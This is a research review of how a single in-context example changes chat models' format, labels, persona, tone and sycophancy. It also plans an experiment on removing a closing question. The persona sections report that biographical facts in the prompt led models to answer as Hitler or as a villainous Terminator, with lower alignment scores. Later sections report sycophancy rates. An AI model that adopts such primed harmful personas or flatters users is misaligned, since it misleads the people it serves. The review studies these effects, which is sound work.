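Şahin and colleagues tested whether models need copying to learn from examples. They trained two models with about 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the training objective every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching token. These made up 31.7% of all tokens. This exclusion removed most of the copying. Early in training, the altered model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model.

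The researchers then gave both models five examples of each of 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital. The altered model's accuracy averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model's 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded examples that contained the right answer, the ordinary model dropped to 15.1% and the altered one scored 22.1%, so part of the ordinary model's score evidently came from copying. The accuracies are low and the main results come from one training run per model, but they show that a model with very little ability to copy can still learn from examples.

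A single example can also convey a task whose answers are not in the prompt. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, report these accuracies for Llama-13B:

| Type of task | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.9% | 69.5% | 84.8% |
| Algorithmic | 15.6% | 73.7% | 88.1% |
| Translation | 7.0% | 57.8% | 83.3% |
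| Linguistic | 12.4% | 56.2% | 88.9% |
| Two-way mappings | 8.3% | 44.8% | 67.2% |

The first example probably helps so much because it identifies a task that the model can already do. The prompts contain no instructions, so a prompt with no examples is only something like "big →", which doesn't show whether the model should translate the word or give its opposite. Copying the example's answer is unlikely to explain the improvement, because it would rarely give the right translation of a different word.

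Part of this information takes a compact form inside the network. Researchers record the activations at the final arrow of a prompt with examples, then insert them at the arrow of a prompt without any. The model often then performs the task. These activations are called a task vector, or a function vector if they come from a few selected attention heads. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that, for a list of opposites, the vector represents finding the opposite in general, not particular pairs of words.

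In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, mainly from Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors extracted after more examples worked better, roughly in line with the models' ordinary accuracy. On the other two tasks, which involved counting, the models also improved with more examples, but the vectors did not capture the improvement.

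Dong and colleagues argue that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration, blended from the original ones. This would explain why it fails on two-way mappings, such as changing lower-case letters to capitals and capitals to lower case. A single demonstration of "a → A" doesn't show what to do with "B". On this task, Llama-7B was always right with ten examples in the prompt but scored 55% with a task vector, because it produced the correct letter without distinguishing the cases.

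When a prompt has several examples, their contributions roughly add up. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and prompts of three, five or ten examples, found that the function vector for the whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of one vector per example. Later examples usually received more attention, consistent with recency bias, but when some examples fitted more than one task, attention shifted towards the unambiguous ones. In one test with ten examples, the share of attention going to the three unambiguous ones rose from 32% to 61% when the examples could influence each other. If the prompt has only one demonstration and it is ambiguous, as the wax reply is, attention cannot shift to a clearer one.

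Copying could remove the closing question even though the wording of the wax reply would make no sense in a reply about basil. If the experimenter writes the wax example as an earlier exchange, its final full stop comes directly before the marker that closes the assistant's turn. An induction head that matched the full stop would make the model more likely to close its turn after the first sentence about basil, before it had generated any question. The habit would disappear even if the model had inferred nothing about questions. None of these experiments tested this. If the explanation is right, the effect should be weaker when the same example is inside the user turn, where something else follows the full stop, although a weaker effect could have other causes.

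## What one demonstration changes in format, labels and accuracy

A single example can make a model much better at following a required format without changing its accuracy on the task. It can also make the model perform worse. Researchers have compared prompts with and without an example on audio tasks, sentence classification, programming and constrained writing, and their results give some idea of what to expect from the wax example.

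### Format

*When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that take both audio and text. The models received 988 recordings and had to transcribe speech, identify the speaker's emotion or gender, or answer a question about the audio. Each prompt also required a format, such as capital letters, JSON (a standard layout for structured data) or an explanation before the answer. The researchers counted how often the replies followed the required format.

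In the main comparison, every prompt stated the format, and the one-shot version added a recording with a correctly formatted answer. In a further condition, the researchers deleted the format instruction, so that only the example showed what they wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice in the results because they ran it with and without reasoning:

| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and one example | One example only |
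|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1% | 55.7% | 22.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1% | 98.6% | 85.1% |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8% | 98.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8% | 91.1% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 91.9% | 99.2% | 73.0% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5% | 98.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 98.7% | 99.7% | 69.3% |

With the instruction in place, the example reduced format failures in every model. BLSP-Emo, an open model with 8.5 billion parameters, broke the required format 328 times without an example and 20 times with one. Gemini's failures fell from 80 to 8 without reasoning, and from 13 to 3 with it.

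Gemini with reasoning gained 1.0 percentage points, while Qwen2-Audio, the weakest model, gained 15.6. On the log-odds scale, Gemini gained more, about 1.5 compared with 0.6 for Qwen2-Audio. The example may well have had a stronger effect on Gemini, which had almost no room to improve, but this estimate is very uncertain because Gemini failed only 13 times without the example and 3 times with it. BLSP-Emo's gain was large on both scales, at 3.2 in log-odds.

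One example was a poor substitute for the instruction in five of the seven rows. DeSTA2.5-Audio followed the format 95.5% of the time when the prompt stated it, and 33.8% when the prompt only showed it. One example probably leaves the rule unclear, because a transcript in capitals doesn't show that every answer must be in capitals. More examples helped when the prompt didn't state the format, and DeSTA2.5-Audio averaged 71.4% over prompts with one to eight examples. When the prompt did state the format, every model's average over one to eight examples was within four points of its one-example result.

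The researchers left out the condition with neither an instruction nor an example, because they considered compliance undefined when the prompt specifies no format. That condition matters most for a study of default behaviour, since it shows how often the model would produce the format anyway. Without it, it is impossible to tell how much of DeSTA2.5-Audio's 33.8% came from the example.

The example's influence also depended on the rest of the prompt. On three of the four tasks, Piao and colleagues removed the task description, leaving only recordings and formatted answers. This raised compliance after one example in six of the seven configurations, for instance from 54.2% to 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni. They suspect that the task descriptions, which they had deliberately worded in many different ways, distracted the models from the pattern in the answers.

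When the prompt described the task, adding examples hardly improved accuracy, even when the examples included reasoning written by a stronger model. The models used the examples mainly to identify the allowed answers and their format.

### Labels

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) compared the probabilities that five chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave to each permitted label. The models did not write their answers freely, so format can't explain the results. One of the three datasets, MNLI, asks whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For instance, "I never knew the man" contradicts "I knew him and liked and respected him."

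The researchers repeated each test with ten random draws of examples. They report macro F1, the average across labels of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With one entailment example, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.634 to 0.686 on MNLI, from 0.771 to 0.822 on QNLI, and from 0.782 to 0.865 on SciTail. Using more examples did not raise its scores any further.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers report the best of eight prompt set-ups for each dataset, chosen after scoring all eight on the same test items. They also reworded the question when they added examples, and they noticed that small changes in wording affected the scores.

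The label on the example made a large difference for some models. An entailment example gave the best one-shot result in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. Mistral-7B was the exception, showing no significant sensitivity to the label. Dikaios and colleagues suggest that entailment examples are more informative. Alternatively, the models may have chosen "entailment" too rarely without an example, and an example with this label may have countered that bias.

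The most extreme shifts were towards a single answer. Dikaios and colleagues report the distance between the labels a model chose and the true ones. Because MNLI's three labels are equally common, one can use that distance to work out how concentrated the model's answers were. Llama-3.2-3B gave any one label at most about 59% of the time with no example, but gave a single label about 94% of the time after one neutral example.

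Phi-4-mini also collapsed to one label on MNLI after a single example, and it did not recover until the prompt held more than five. With 15 examples it scored 0.806, up from 0.508 with none. Whether examples appear to help or harm this model therefore depends on how many the experimenter tries.

### One example of each kind

Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, asked three models whether Turkish sentences contained a light verb, which adds little meaning of its own because a noun carries most of it. For example, "duydu" means "heard" in a sentence about a sound in the corridor, but it is a light verb in "büyük saygı duydu" ("felt great respect").

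The prompt they call one-shot contains two demonstrations, as printed in their appendix, with one sentence of each kind. It therefore measures the effect of a contrasting pair, which leaves much less doubt about the rule than a single example would. Their test set had 49 sentences with light verbs and 98 without. The results were as follows:

| Model | Light verbs found, no examples | Light verbs found, two examples | False alarms, no examples | False alarms, two examples |
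|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 49 | 43 of 49 | 3 of 98 | 61 of 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 49 | 41 of 49 | 3 of 98 | 18 of 98 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 of 49 | 24 of 49 | 11 of 98 | 2 of 98 |

Without examples, all three models answered "no" almost every time. With the pair of examples, Llama's errors were mostly false alarms and Qwen's were mostly misses. Llama's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.4%, even though it now found most of the light verbs.

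Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the examples mainly changed how readily the models answer "yes" (their decision threshold). That fits Llama fairly well, because a lower threshold produces both more correct detections and more false alarms. But Qwen found 18 more light verbs and made 9 fewer false alarms, so it must have become better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. GPT-OSS-20B also improved at this, since its detections rose far more than its false alarms.

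Recency bias is unlikely to explain Llama's swing towards "yes", because the last example in the printed prompt has the answer "no". Some of the swing may be due to a change in layout that came with the examples. In the Turkish zero-shot prompt, the sentence to classify comes before the definition of a light verb, but in the prompt with examples it comes at the end.

### Code

In *PROBE* (2026), Nogueira, Vieira and Campos gave six models 1,651 programming problems in five languages and generated five solutions to each. Adding an example changed the proportion of problems solved at the first attempt by at most one percentage point, whether they grouped the results by model or by language. They note that their instructions already described the input and output formats in detail, so the example added little new information.

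The example also differed from the others in this section because it gave only one test input and the output a correct program should print for it. A demonstration would have been another problem with its full solution. The researchers chose the shortest available test to save space, and a short test may reveal less about the problem. Their result therefore shows that a sample test case adds little to a detailed specification, but it doesn't show whether a worked solution would help.

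Error messages were more useful. When Nogueira and colleagues told the models how their programs had failed and allowed up to two revisions, success at the first attempt rose by about 5 points on average, mostly because fewer programs failed to compile. A compiler message shows what is wrong with a particular program, which the problem description could not. Part of the gain may come from having more tries.

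### A template that most models did not use

*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) asked 36 chat models to write a sentence using four given words in a given order, with 27,648 prompts per model. It tested an example in which the words were "apple place tree pick" and the reply was "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." A model could have got full marks by reusing that sentence with each new set of words.

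The example clearly helped two of the largest models. Llama-3.1-405B used all the words in the right order 74.4% of the time without the example and 87.8% with it, and Llama-3.3-70B went from 66.8% to 75.8%. GPT-4o gained less than 3 points. Most of the other models did worse with the example, and Mistral-7B dropped from 40.7% to 22.1%.

The example still affected Mistral-7B's output. The average share of the required words that it included rose from 81.3% to 86.8%, although it put them in the wrong order more often. Most of the other models also included more of the words. Sakai and colleagues found that the models often wrote natural sentences instead of following the template, and they attribute this to patterns learned in training.

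The variety of the sentences supports this explanation. The test includes all 24 orders of each set of four words, so a model that copied the template would write 24 different sentences. But Mistral-large's proportion of distinct sentences fell from 76.5% to 48.6%, so it evidently wrote the same sentence for several orders. As with GPT-4 and biased addition, the example seems to have strengthened a familiar behaviour and weakened the one it demonstrated.

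The short instruction "in the specified order", which all these prompts contained, helped more than the example. Adding it to a prompt without the example raised Llama-3.1-405B's score from 19.0% to 74.4%, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds. Adding the example as well increased the log-odds by about another 0.9. For most of the other models, the instruction helped at least a little and the example lowered the score.

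### When one example helps

The table below lists the main comparisons. The Turkish rows are for prompts with two examples, and the MNLI sample size is the number of random draws of examples.

| Model | Task and measure | Zero-shot | One-shot | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP-Emo | Following a stated format | 66.8% | 98.0% | 988 recordings |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Following a stated format | 98.7% | 99.7% | 988 recordings |
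| Llama-3.1-8B | MNLI, macro F1 | 0.634 | 0.686 | 10 draws |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MNLI, macro F1 | 0.395 | 0.454 | 10 draws |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Turkish light verbs, accuracy | 64.6% | 54.4% | 147 sentences |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Turkish light verbs, accuracy | 63.3% | 81.6% | 147 sentences |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Code, unit tests passed | 68% | about 70% | 1,651 problems in five languages |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Four words in a set order | 74.4% | 87.8% | 27,648 prompts |
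| Mistral-7B | Four words in a set order | 40.7% | 22.1% | 27,648 prompts |

An example may help most when it supplies information the instructions lack. Two results are consistent with this. In the code benchmark, the specification was detailed and the example changed almost nothing. Dong and colleagues found large one-shot gains with prompts that contained no instructions.

The audio results contradict the rule. One example removed about 94% of BLSP-Emo's formatting failures, even though the prompts already stated the required format in words. The word-order test also counts against the rule, because the template was new information that would have solved every item, but most models did worse with it.

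The reason a model fails without an example may better predict whether the example will help. Audio models can write in capitals but often don't by default, and an example can correct this by making capitals more likely. A sample output is unlikely to help a programming model that picks the wrong algorithm.

Even then, a model that can produce the behaviour may not do so. Any of the 36 models could presumably write "My favorite words are" followed by a list, but most strongly tended to write ordinary sentences. The example has to outweigh that tendency and make clear which of its features matters. This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these researchers set out to test it. A proper test would run the same items with an instruction alone, an example alone, both, and neither.

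The closing question resembles the formatting failures more than the programming ones, because any chat model can stop after giving advice. The prompt with the wax example has no instruction about endings, so the closest comparison is with the audio models given one example and no format instruction, whose compliance ranged from 23% to 85%. An ordinary ending is less unusual than JSON and may need less evidence, but that range is a good reason not to expect the same result from every model.

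### Models that reason before answering

Developers have sometimes advised against using examples with reasoning models. In its 2025 report on R1, an open reasoning model, DeepSeek said that few-shot prompts consistently made the model perform worse. It recommended that users describe the problem and the output format without examples.

This advice is about how few-shot prompts in general affect performance, so it doesn't settle what one example does to a habit. A consistent drop in performance does suggest that examples influence a reasoning model. An experimenter who wants to remove a closing question might accept a small loss of accuracy, but would need to measure that loss.

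Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only model here that researchers tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning alone cut its formatting failures from 80 to 13, and adding the example reduced them further. When the example was the only guide to the format, compliance was 69.3% with reasoning and 73.0% without. The confidence intervals overlap, and compliance was higher with reasoning on the three tasks that Piao and colleagues analysed separately. Reasoning apparently made Gemini better at following stated instructions but not at inferring the format from one example.

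GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, and its accuracy on the Turkish sentences rose from 66.7% to 82.3% with two examples in the prompt. Karakaş and Şimşek do not report how much reasoning they allowed, so this is only weak evidence that examples can help models that reason first.

None of these studies isolates the effect of one demonstration on a current frontier model, and their newest models date from 2025. Nguyen and colleagues tested newer models, but their examples were numbers, not worked replies. It is still unknown whether one example changes the format or labels of a current frontier model's output more or less than it did in these older models.

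## What one demonstration changes in persona, tone and values

The wax reply has no greeting or closing offer and could have come from a household manual. A model that continues in that voice would drop the closing question, along with the praise, the apologies and the rest of the assistant's manner. An example can therefore change a habit by changing the model's persona, even if the example doesn't describe a persona.

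### Harmless facts about a person

In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues posted an experiment on the forum LessWrong in which they tried to change a model's persona with biographical facts. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models (trained them further) on such facts and found that the models then answered unrelated questions differently. Berczi and colleagues put the facts in the prompt instead and left the weights unchanged.

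Each fact was a question with a first-person answer about Adolf Hitler's life, such as "Where were you born?" and "I was born in Austria near the German border." Other facts covered his favourite music and daily habits. No single fact identified him, and none was about politics or ethics.

One of ten test questions followed the facts. Five were about identity, such as the speaker's name, parents and year of birth. The other five were unrelated to biography, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?" For each number of facts, the researchers asked every question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 replies of each type. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler. It also scored the other replies for alignment from 0 to 100, with low scores for replies that expressed harmful values.

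Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, answered as Hitler half the time after about six facts and almost always after 15. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues fitted this S-shaped curve well. Llama's alignment score on the five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53, according to the report's summary. In the main text, the score is 20 to 30 with 32 facts. The two figures may be for different numbers of facts, since the 53 appears in the same sentence as a mention of ten facts.

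An average of 53 could mean that every reply became moderately worse, or that about 42% of the replies scored zero and the rest were as good as before. The second possibility would fit a model that switches between two personas, but we can't tell from the average alone which one happened.

GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler in up to about 90% of its replies, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. The identity questions look just like the facts, so a model can answer them by continuing the pattern. The other five require it to apply the character to a new kind of question, and GPT-4.1 apparently did this much less than Llama.

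These results come from a forum report with rounded figures, posted before the researchers had released their full paper or code. Another team has since used the same method on the same Llama model with other characters.

### What a single fact does

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They collected 25 replies to identity questions for each character, or 375 for each number of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 judged these replies. It also rated answers to open-ended questions from 0, for a generic assistant, to 100, for a reply deeply in character. Some of their results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

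| Facts in the prompt | Replies that adopt the identity | In-character rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

One fact had no visible effect on identity. With more facts, results for individual characters varied widely around the averages. The model adopted the more famous characters 80% to 100% of the time and some obscure ones never. Hitler's fame may be why Llama needed only about six facts to reach 50% in the forum experiment.

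The first fact may have had an effect despite the count of zero, because even a large shift in log-odds can fail to show up in 375 replies if the persona starts out rare enough. But it is also plausible that one fact is weak evidence. Millions of people were born in Austria near the German border, and it takes further facts to single out one of them.

Sturgeon and colleagues got much better results when they replaced the facts with a system prompt that named the character and described their era and manner of speaking. Llama then adopted the identity in every reply, partly because it no longer had to work out the name from the facts.

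### The Terminator and the date

One persona did appear after a single fact. The Terminator is a robot that tries to kill the heroine in a film set in 1984 and protects her son in a sequel set in 1995. Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 facts about the character and a prefix stating one of the two years. With the 1984 prefix and one fact, about 44% of replies took on the identity of the evil Terminator, and with more facts the rate levelled off at 70% to 79%. With the 1995 prefix, the rate stayed between about 2% and 8%.

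The 1995 condition is a matched control because it keeps the same character, layout and prompt length and changes only the year. If a question-and-answer format or any mention of a film robot were enough to make GPT-4.1 sound like a villain, the 1995 prompts would have done so too. The two conditions differ by about 2.2 to 3.7 on the log-odds scale, which is large for a change of date. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from about 35% to 54% if it comes from 100 replies, as in the main experiment.

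However, both prompts contain a fact, so this comparison tests only the effect of the date. Measuring the effect of the fact would require comparing the 1984 prompt with one fact to the 1984 prompt with none. The researchers write that GPT-4.1 was "jumping" to 44% at one fact, which implies a lower rate without it, but they don't give that rate. The date alone might already suggest the film to a model that has just been asked who it is.

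The control also can't show whether GPT-4.1 kept its assistant persona in the 1995 condition. The model may have answered as the protective Terminator, which a count of evil replies wouldn't detect. The example could therefore have changed the persona in both conditions, with the date affecting only which version of the character appeared.

Llama was much less affected here, with about 30% evil replies after 32 facts, although it had adopted the Hitler persona more readily than GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues suggest that susceptibility depends on how well the training data represents a persona. The order of the models reversed between the two personas, so that can't be the whole explanation unless the models' training data differ a lot. Further training may also have made GPT-4.1 more reluctant to speak as a real mass murderer than as a film villain.

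### Where facts did not change the persona

The method failed with three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Even 90 examples produced essentially no change in persona. But 32 facts about the US presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Washington led to president-related replies 40% to 60% of the time.

The bird names are the most informative failure, because fine-tuning on archaic bird names had made a model speak like someone living in the 1800s. Berczi and colleagues argue that a prompt can produce a persona only if its examples point to a coherent character the model learned in training. A list of bird names doesn't require a character, since "this is a list of bird names" explains it completely. The wax example doesn't require one either, because it fits a plain household tip as well as it fits any particular speaker. But the comparison with fine-tuning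 is not quite fair, because fine-tuning usually goes through the examples several times and changes the weights each time.

The effect on values also depended on the choice of questions. With 38 questions instead of five, Llama's alignment score fell from about 91 to 74. On the subset drawn from tests of emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model express harmful values generally, the score fell from about 91 to 68. Many of the other questions, especially those about AI and society, gave the persona little chance to show. A dictator persona, for example, is more likely to show in an answer about ruling the world than in one about daily life. The headline drop to 53 is therefore a poor estimate of how the persona would affect ordinary requests.

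Formatting can also limit when a model adopts a persona. In another test, the researchers mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put tags around only the Hitler facts. Llama then answered as Hitler nearly every time the test question had tags, and stayed closer to the usual assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the result. A demonstration may therefore shape the manner of a reply only when the request looks like the one in the demonstration.

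### Playing a part or changing a belief

A model can speak as Darwin without changing how it represents the facts of biology. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with truth probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether it represents a statement as true. They compared falsehoods that a character would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible ether carries light waves, with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

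With 32 facts in the prompt, Llama's probe scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell less for the falsehoods the character would have believed. In one middle layer, this difference averaged 0.88 on the probe's scale. Neutral Wikipedia-style questions and answers produced a difference of 0.33, and facts about the other characters produced 0.67. The claim in the paper's main text that these controls do not reproduce the effect is too strong for Llama, because facts about the other characters produced about three-quarters of it. On Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, none of the controls produced a positive difference.

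Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt change what a model says but change its internal representation of truth little. They used the controls only with the truth probes, so it is still unclear how often neutral exchanges would lead a model to claim a false identity. Berczi and colleagues mention early findings that models sometimes show awareness that they are imitating someone. Low alignment scores in these experiments may therefore come from the model playing a role it infers the user wants.

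### Assistant-like examples against a fine-tuned persona

Berczi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 Hitler facts and then filled the prompt with answers typical of an assistant. For example, the answer to "Do you wear glasses?" was that an AI has no physical form.

After two epochs (passes through the training facts), the model claimed to be Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five epochs, it claimed to be Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%. The researchers suggest that training had made the prior too strong for the prompt to shift.

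The examples may have been equally persuasive at both stages. If they lowered the log-odds of the persona by 3 each time, the rate would fall from 71% to 11% at the first stage but only from 99% to 83% at the second. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real data concern alignment, not identity.

In the models fine-tuned for one or two epochs, four and eight assistant examples made the Hitler persona more common, the opposite of the intended effect. Further examples then reduced it. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer layout at first triggered the persona because it resembled the fine-tuning data, and that it took more examples for the content of the answers to outweigh this effect. The report gives no result for one assistant example, but this pattern suggests that a single example could also have made the persona more common.

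Matching the format mattered here too. Another version of GPT-4.1 had learned to show the persona only when a tag was present, which it did 60% of the time. Assistant examples with the tag reduced this to 0%. With untagged examples, the rate was 72%, and the researchers conclude that such examples strengthen the persona. But if each rate comes from 100 replies, the 12-point difference could be due to chance.

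### The assistant manner itself

The helpful assistant is also a persona, and a few examples can produce much of it in a base model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first examined what chat training adds. They took replies from Llama-2-7b-chat and checked what the base version would have predicted at each token. The base model's top choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92.2% of the time.

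The tokens on which the base and chat models differed most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words used in refusals and safety warnings. Lin and colleagues also note that chat models often produce tokens that encourage the user to keep asking questions. This supports the idea that the closing question is part of a general assistant manner learned in training. The models differed less towards the end of a reply, where the base model had more of the chat model's text to continue. So a base model that has been led into a chatty opening may produce a chatty ending without further help.

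The researchers then tried to produce this manner without training, using a prompt called URIAL. It normally contains three examples and a system prompt that asks for helpful, polite, honest and harmless replies. The example replies open by engaging with the question, set out the details in a list and finish with a friendly summary. One version of the prompt had only a single example, about renewable energy. GPT-4 scored the replies of Llama-2-70B from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT scored their safety:

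| Version of Llama-2-70B | Helpfulness | Engagement | Safety | Average of six scores | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no example | 3.70 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.33 | 167 |
| Base, system prompt and one example | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 155 |
| Base, system prompt and three examples | 4.72 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 | 171 |
| Chat model | 4.50 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 258 |

The one-example prompt accounted for over 90% of the improvement in the average score. It brought the base model close to the chat version, with replies about 100 words shorter. But the step from the first row to the second adds the system prompt as well as the example, so it doesn't isolate the example's effect. For instance, the safety score rose by more than three points, although the example was about renewable energy and contained nothing about harmful requests. The system prompt probably caused most of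 that rise.

A comparison on the smaller Llama-2-7B suggests how much the style of the examples matters. Plain examples with brief answers reduced the average reply from 162 words to 87 and hardly changed the engagement score (3.09 to 3.23). With the three restyled examples, replies averaged 200 words and scored 4.65 for engagement, though the system prompt was again added.

### How much of this came from the examples?

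In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. They found sampling settings mattered more than the original work had suggested. With the temperature at zero and a penalty on repeated tokens, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with the full URIAL prompt.

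They also ran every combination of the three examples, with and without the written rules. This is the cleaner ablation because it includes single examples without a system prompt. First-turn MT-Bench scores rose with the number of examples, and the rules made no significant difference. MT-Bench mainly measures how well a model follows instructions, so the system prompt could still have caused the rise in safety scores.

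The replies in the examples contributed far more than the questions. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the first-turn score was 6.52 with no examples, 5.90 with only the three example questions, 6.94 with only their replies, and 6.99 with both. Replacing the replies with ones written for a different category of question, so that even the style was wrong, lowered the score to 4.13. If the same holds for a single example in a chat model, the wax reply matters much more than the wax question, provided the reply fits the question.

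The choice of one example can also make a large difference. Adding a fourth example to URIAL raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, almost as large a gain as the first three examples had produced together. But the researchers had picked that example from 100 candidates by their scores on the same benchmark, so the gain is probably inflated.

The imitation weakened after the first turn. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the finished GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. Adding more single-turn examples generally lowered second-turn scores. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. An example may therefore remove the closing question from the next reply but not from the one after.

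These are all base models. Examples easily get a base model to act as an assistant, but that is little evidence of how easily one example would displace the assistant in a chat model.

### Flattery, warmth and length

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that, without earlier context, excessive agreement appeared in 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% from Claude Sonnet 4, 41% from GPT 5.1, 61% from Llama 4 Scout and 73% from GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding synthetic conversations that revealed nothing about the particular user was associated with increases of 5% for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9% for Gemini and 15% for Llama. These conversations did not demonstrate flattery, so an example written as an earlier exchange might make some models more agreeable whatever it shows.

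Several examples in the prompt can reduce sycophancy. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) used prompts with three or eight examples. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer and the reply gave the right one. In others, the user was right and the reply agreed and explained why. On average, the examples raised honesty by 11.7 percentage points and reduced sycophancy by 13.4. Every example also contained step-by-step reasoning, which may have helped regardless of whether the reply agreed with the user. The experiment didn't test a single example, so it can't show how much of the change the first one would produce.

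Instructions have produced larger reductions in newer models, though on a different test. In *FIGS* (2026), prompts that asked for accuracy cut sycophancy by 22 to 65 points across Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also caused what the paper calls the paternalism trap. On a separate set of 100 scenarios, Gemini failed 26 points more often and GPT-5.6 Sol 15 points more often, even when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. An example meant to remove flattery could do the same, so an experimenter should measure warmth too.

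Length seems easier to change than accuracy. *LittleLearner* (2026) gave a 5-billion-parameter model several worked arithmetic problems, keeping the questions the same and varying the style of the solutions. The model adjusted its output length to match the examples, but only solutions in natural prose made it more accurate than it was without examples. The other styles made it less accurate. *Show and Tell* (2025) compared examples with instructions for controlling code style over several turns. It interprets examples as fixing the surface form of the next output, while instructions continue to apply in later turns.

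The evidence that one example changes style is less consistent. The sentence template that Sakai and colleagues tested also demonstrated a style, but most of their models kept writing natural sentences. For the wax example, the most likely change is probably a shorter basil reply. That reply might leave out the closing question simply because it is short, with the model's persona otherwise unchanged.

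## Choosing the control and treatment prompts

Suppose 80% of a model's replies to household questions end with a question, and this falls to 30% when the wax example comes first. The model may have copied the example's plain ending. But the example also makes the prompt longer, introduces the topic of housekeeping and shows a short reply in the imperative. If the experimenter writes it as an earlier exchange, the basil request becomes the second turn of a conversation. Any example also hints that the next answer should resemble it. Comparing the prompt with and without the example tests all of these differences at once. Almost any extra text can change a habit, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clarifying questions in HumanAgencyBench.

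To separate the effects of an example's features, researchers write several control prompts, each of which keeps some features and changes others. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) used eight conditions in a game where people describe abstract shapes to each other over many rounds. The prompt held earlier rounds of the same game in their original order, the same rounds shuffled or reversed, rounds from other games, or nothing. Comparing the original order with the shuffled one isolates the effect of order, because both prompts contain the same rounds.

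### No example, and a neutral one

The simplest control prompt contains only the request, "How do I keep cut basil fresh?" It gives the default rate, which is needed to tell whether the other prompts raised or lowered it. If the treatment prompt produces a different rate, something about the example matters, but it could be any of the features listed above.

A neutral demonstration is hard to make completely neutral, because an example that lacks a behaviour is also weak evidence against it. This hardly matters when the behaviour is rare by default. If a model almost never answers in JSON, an example in ordinary prose can't lower the rate much.

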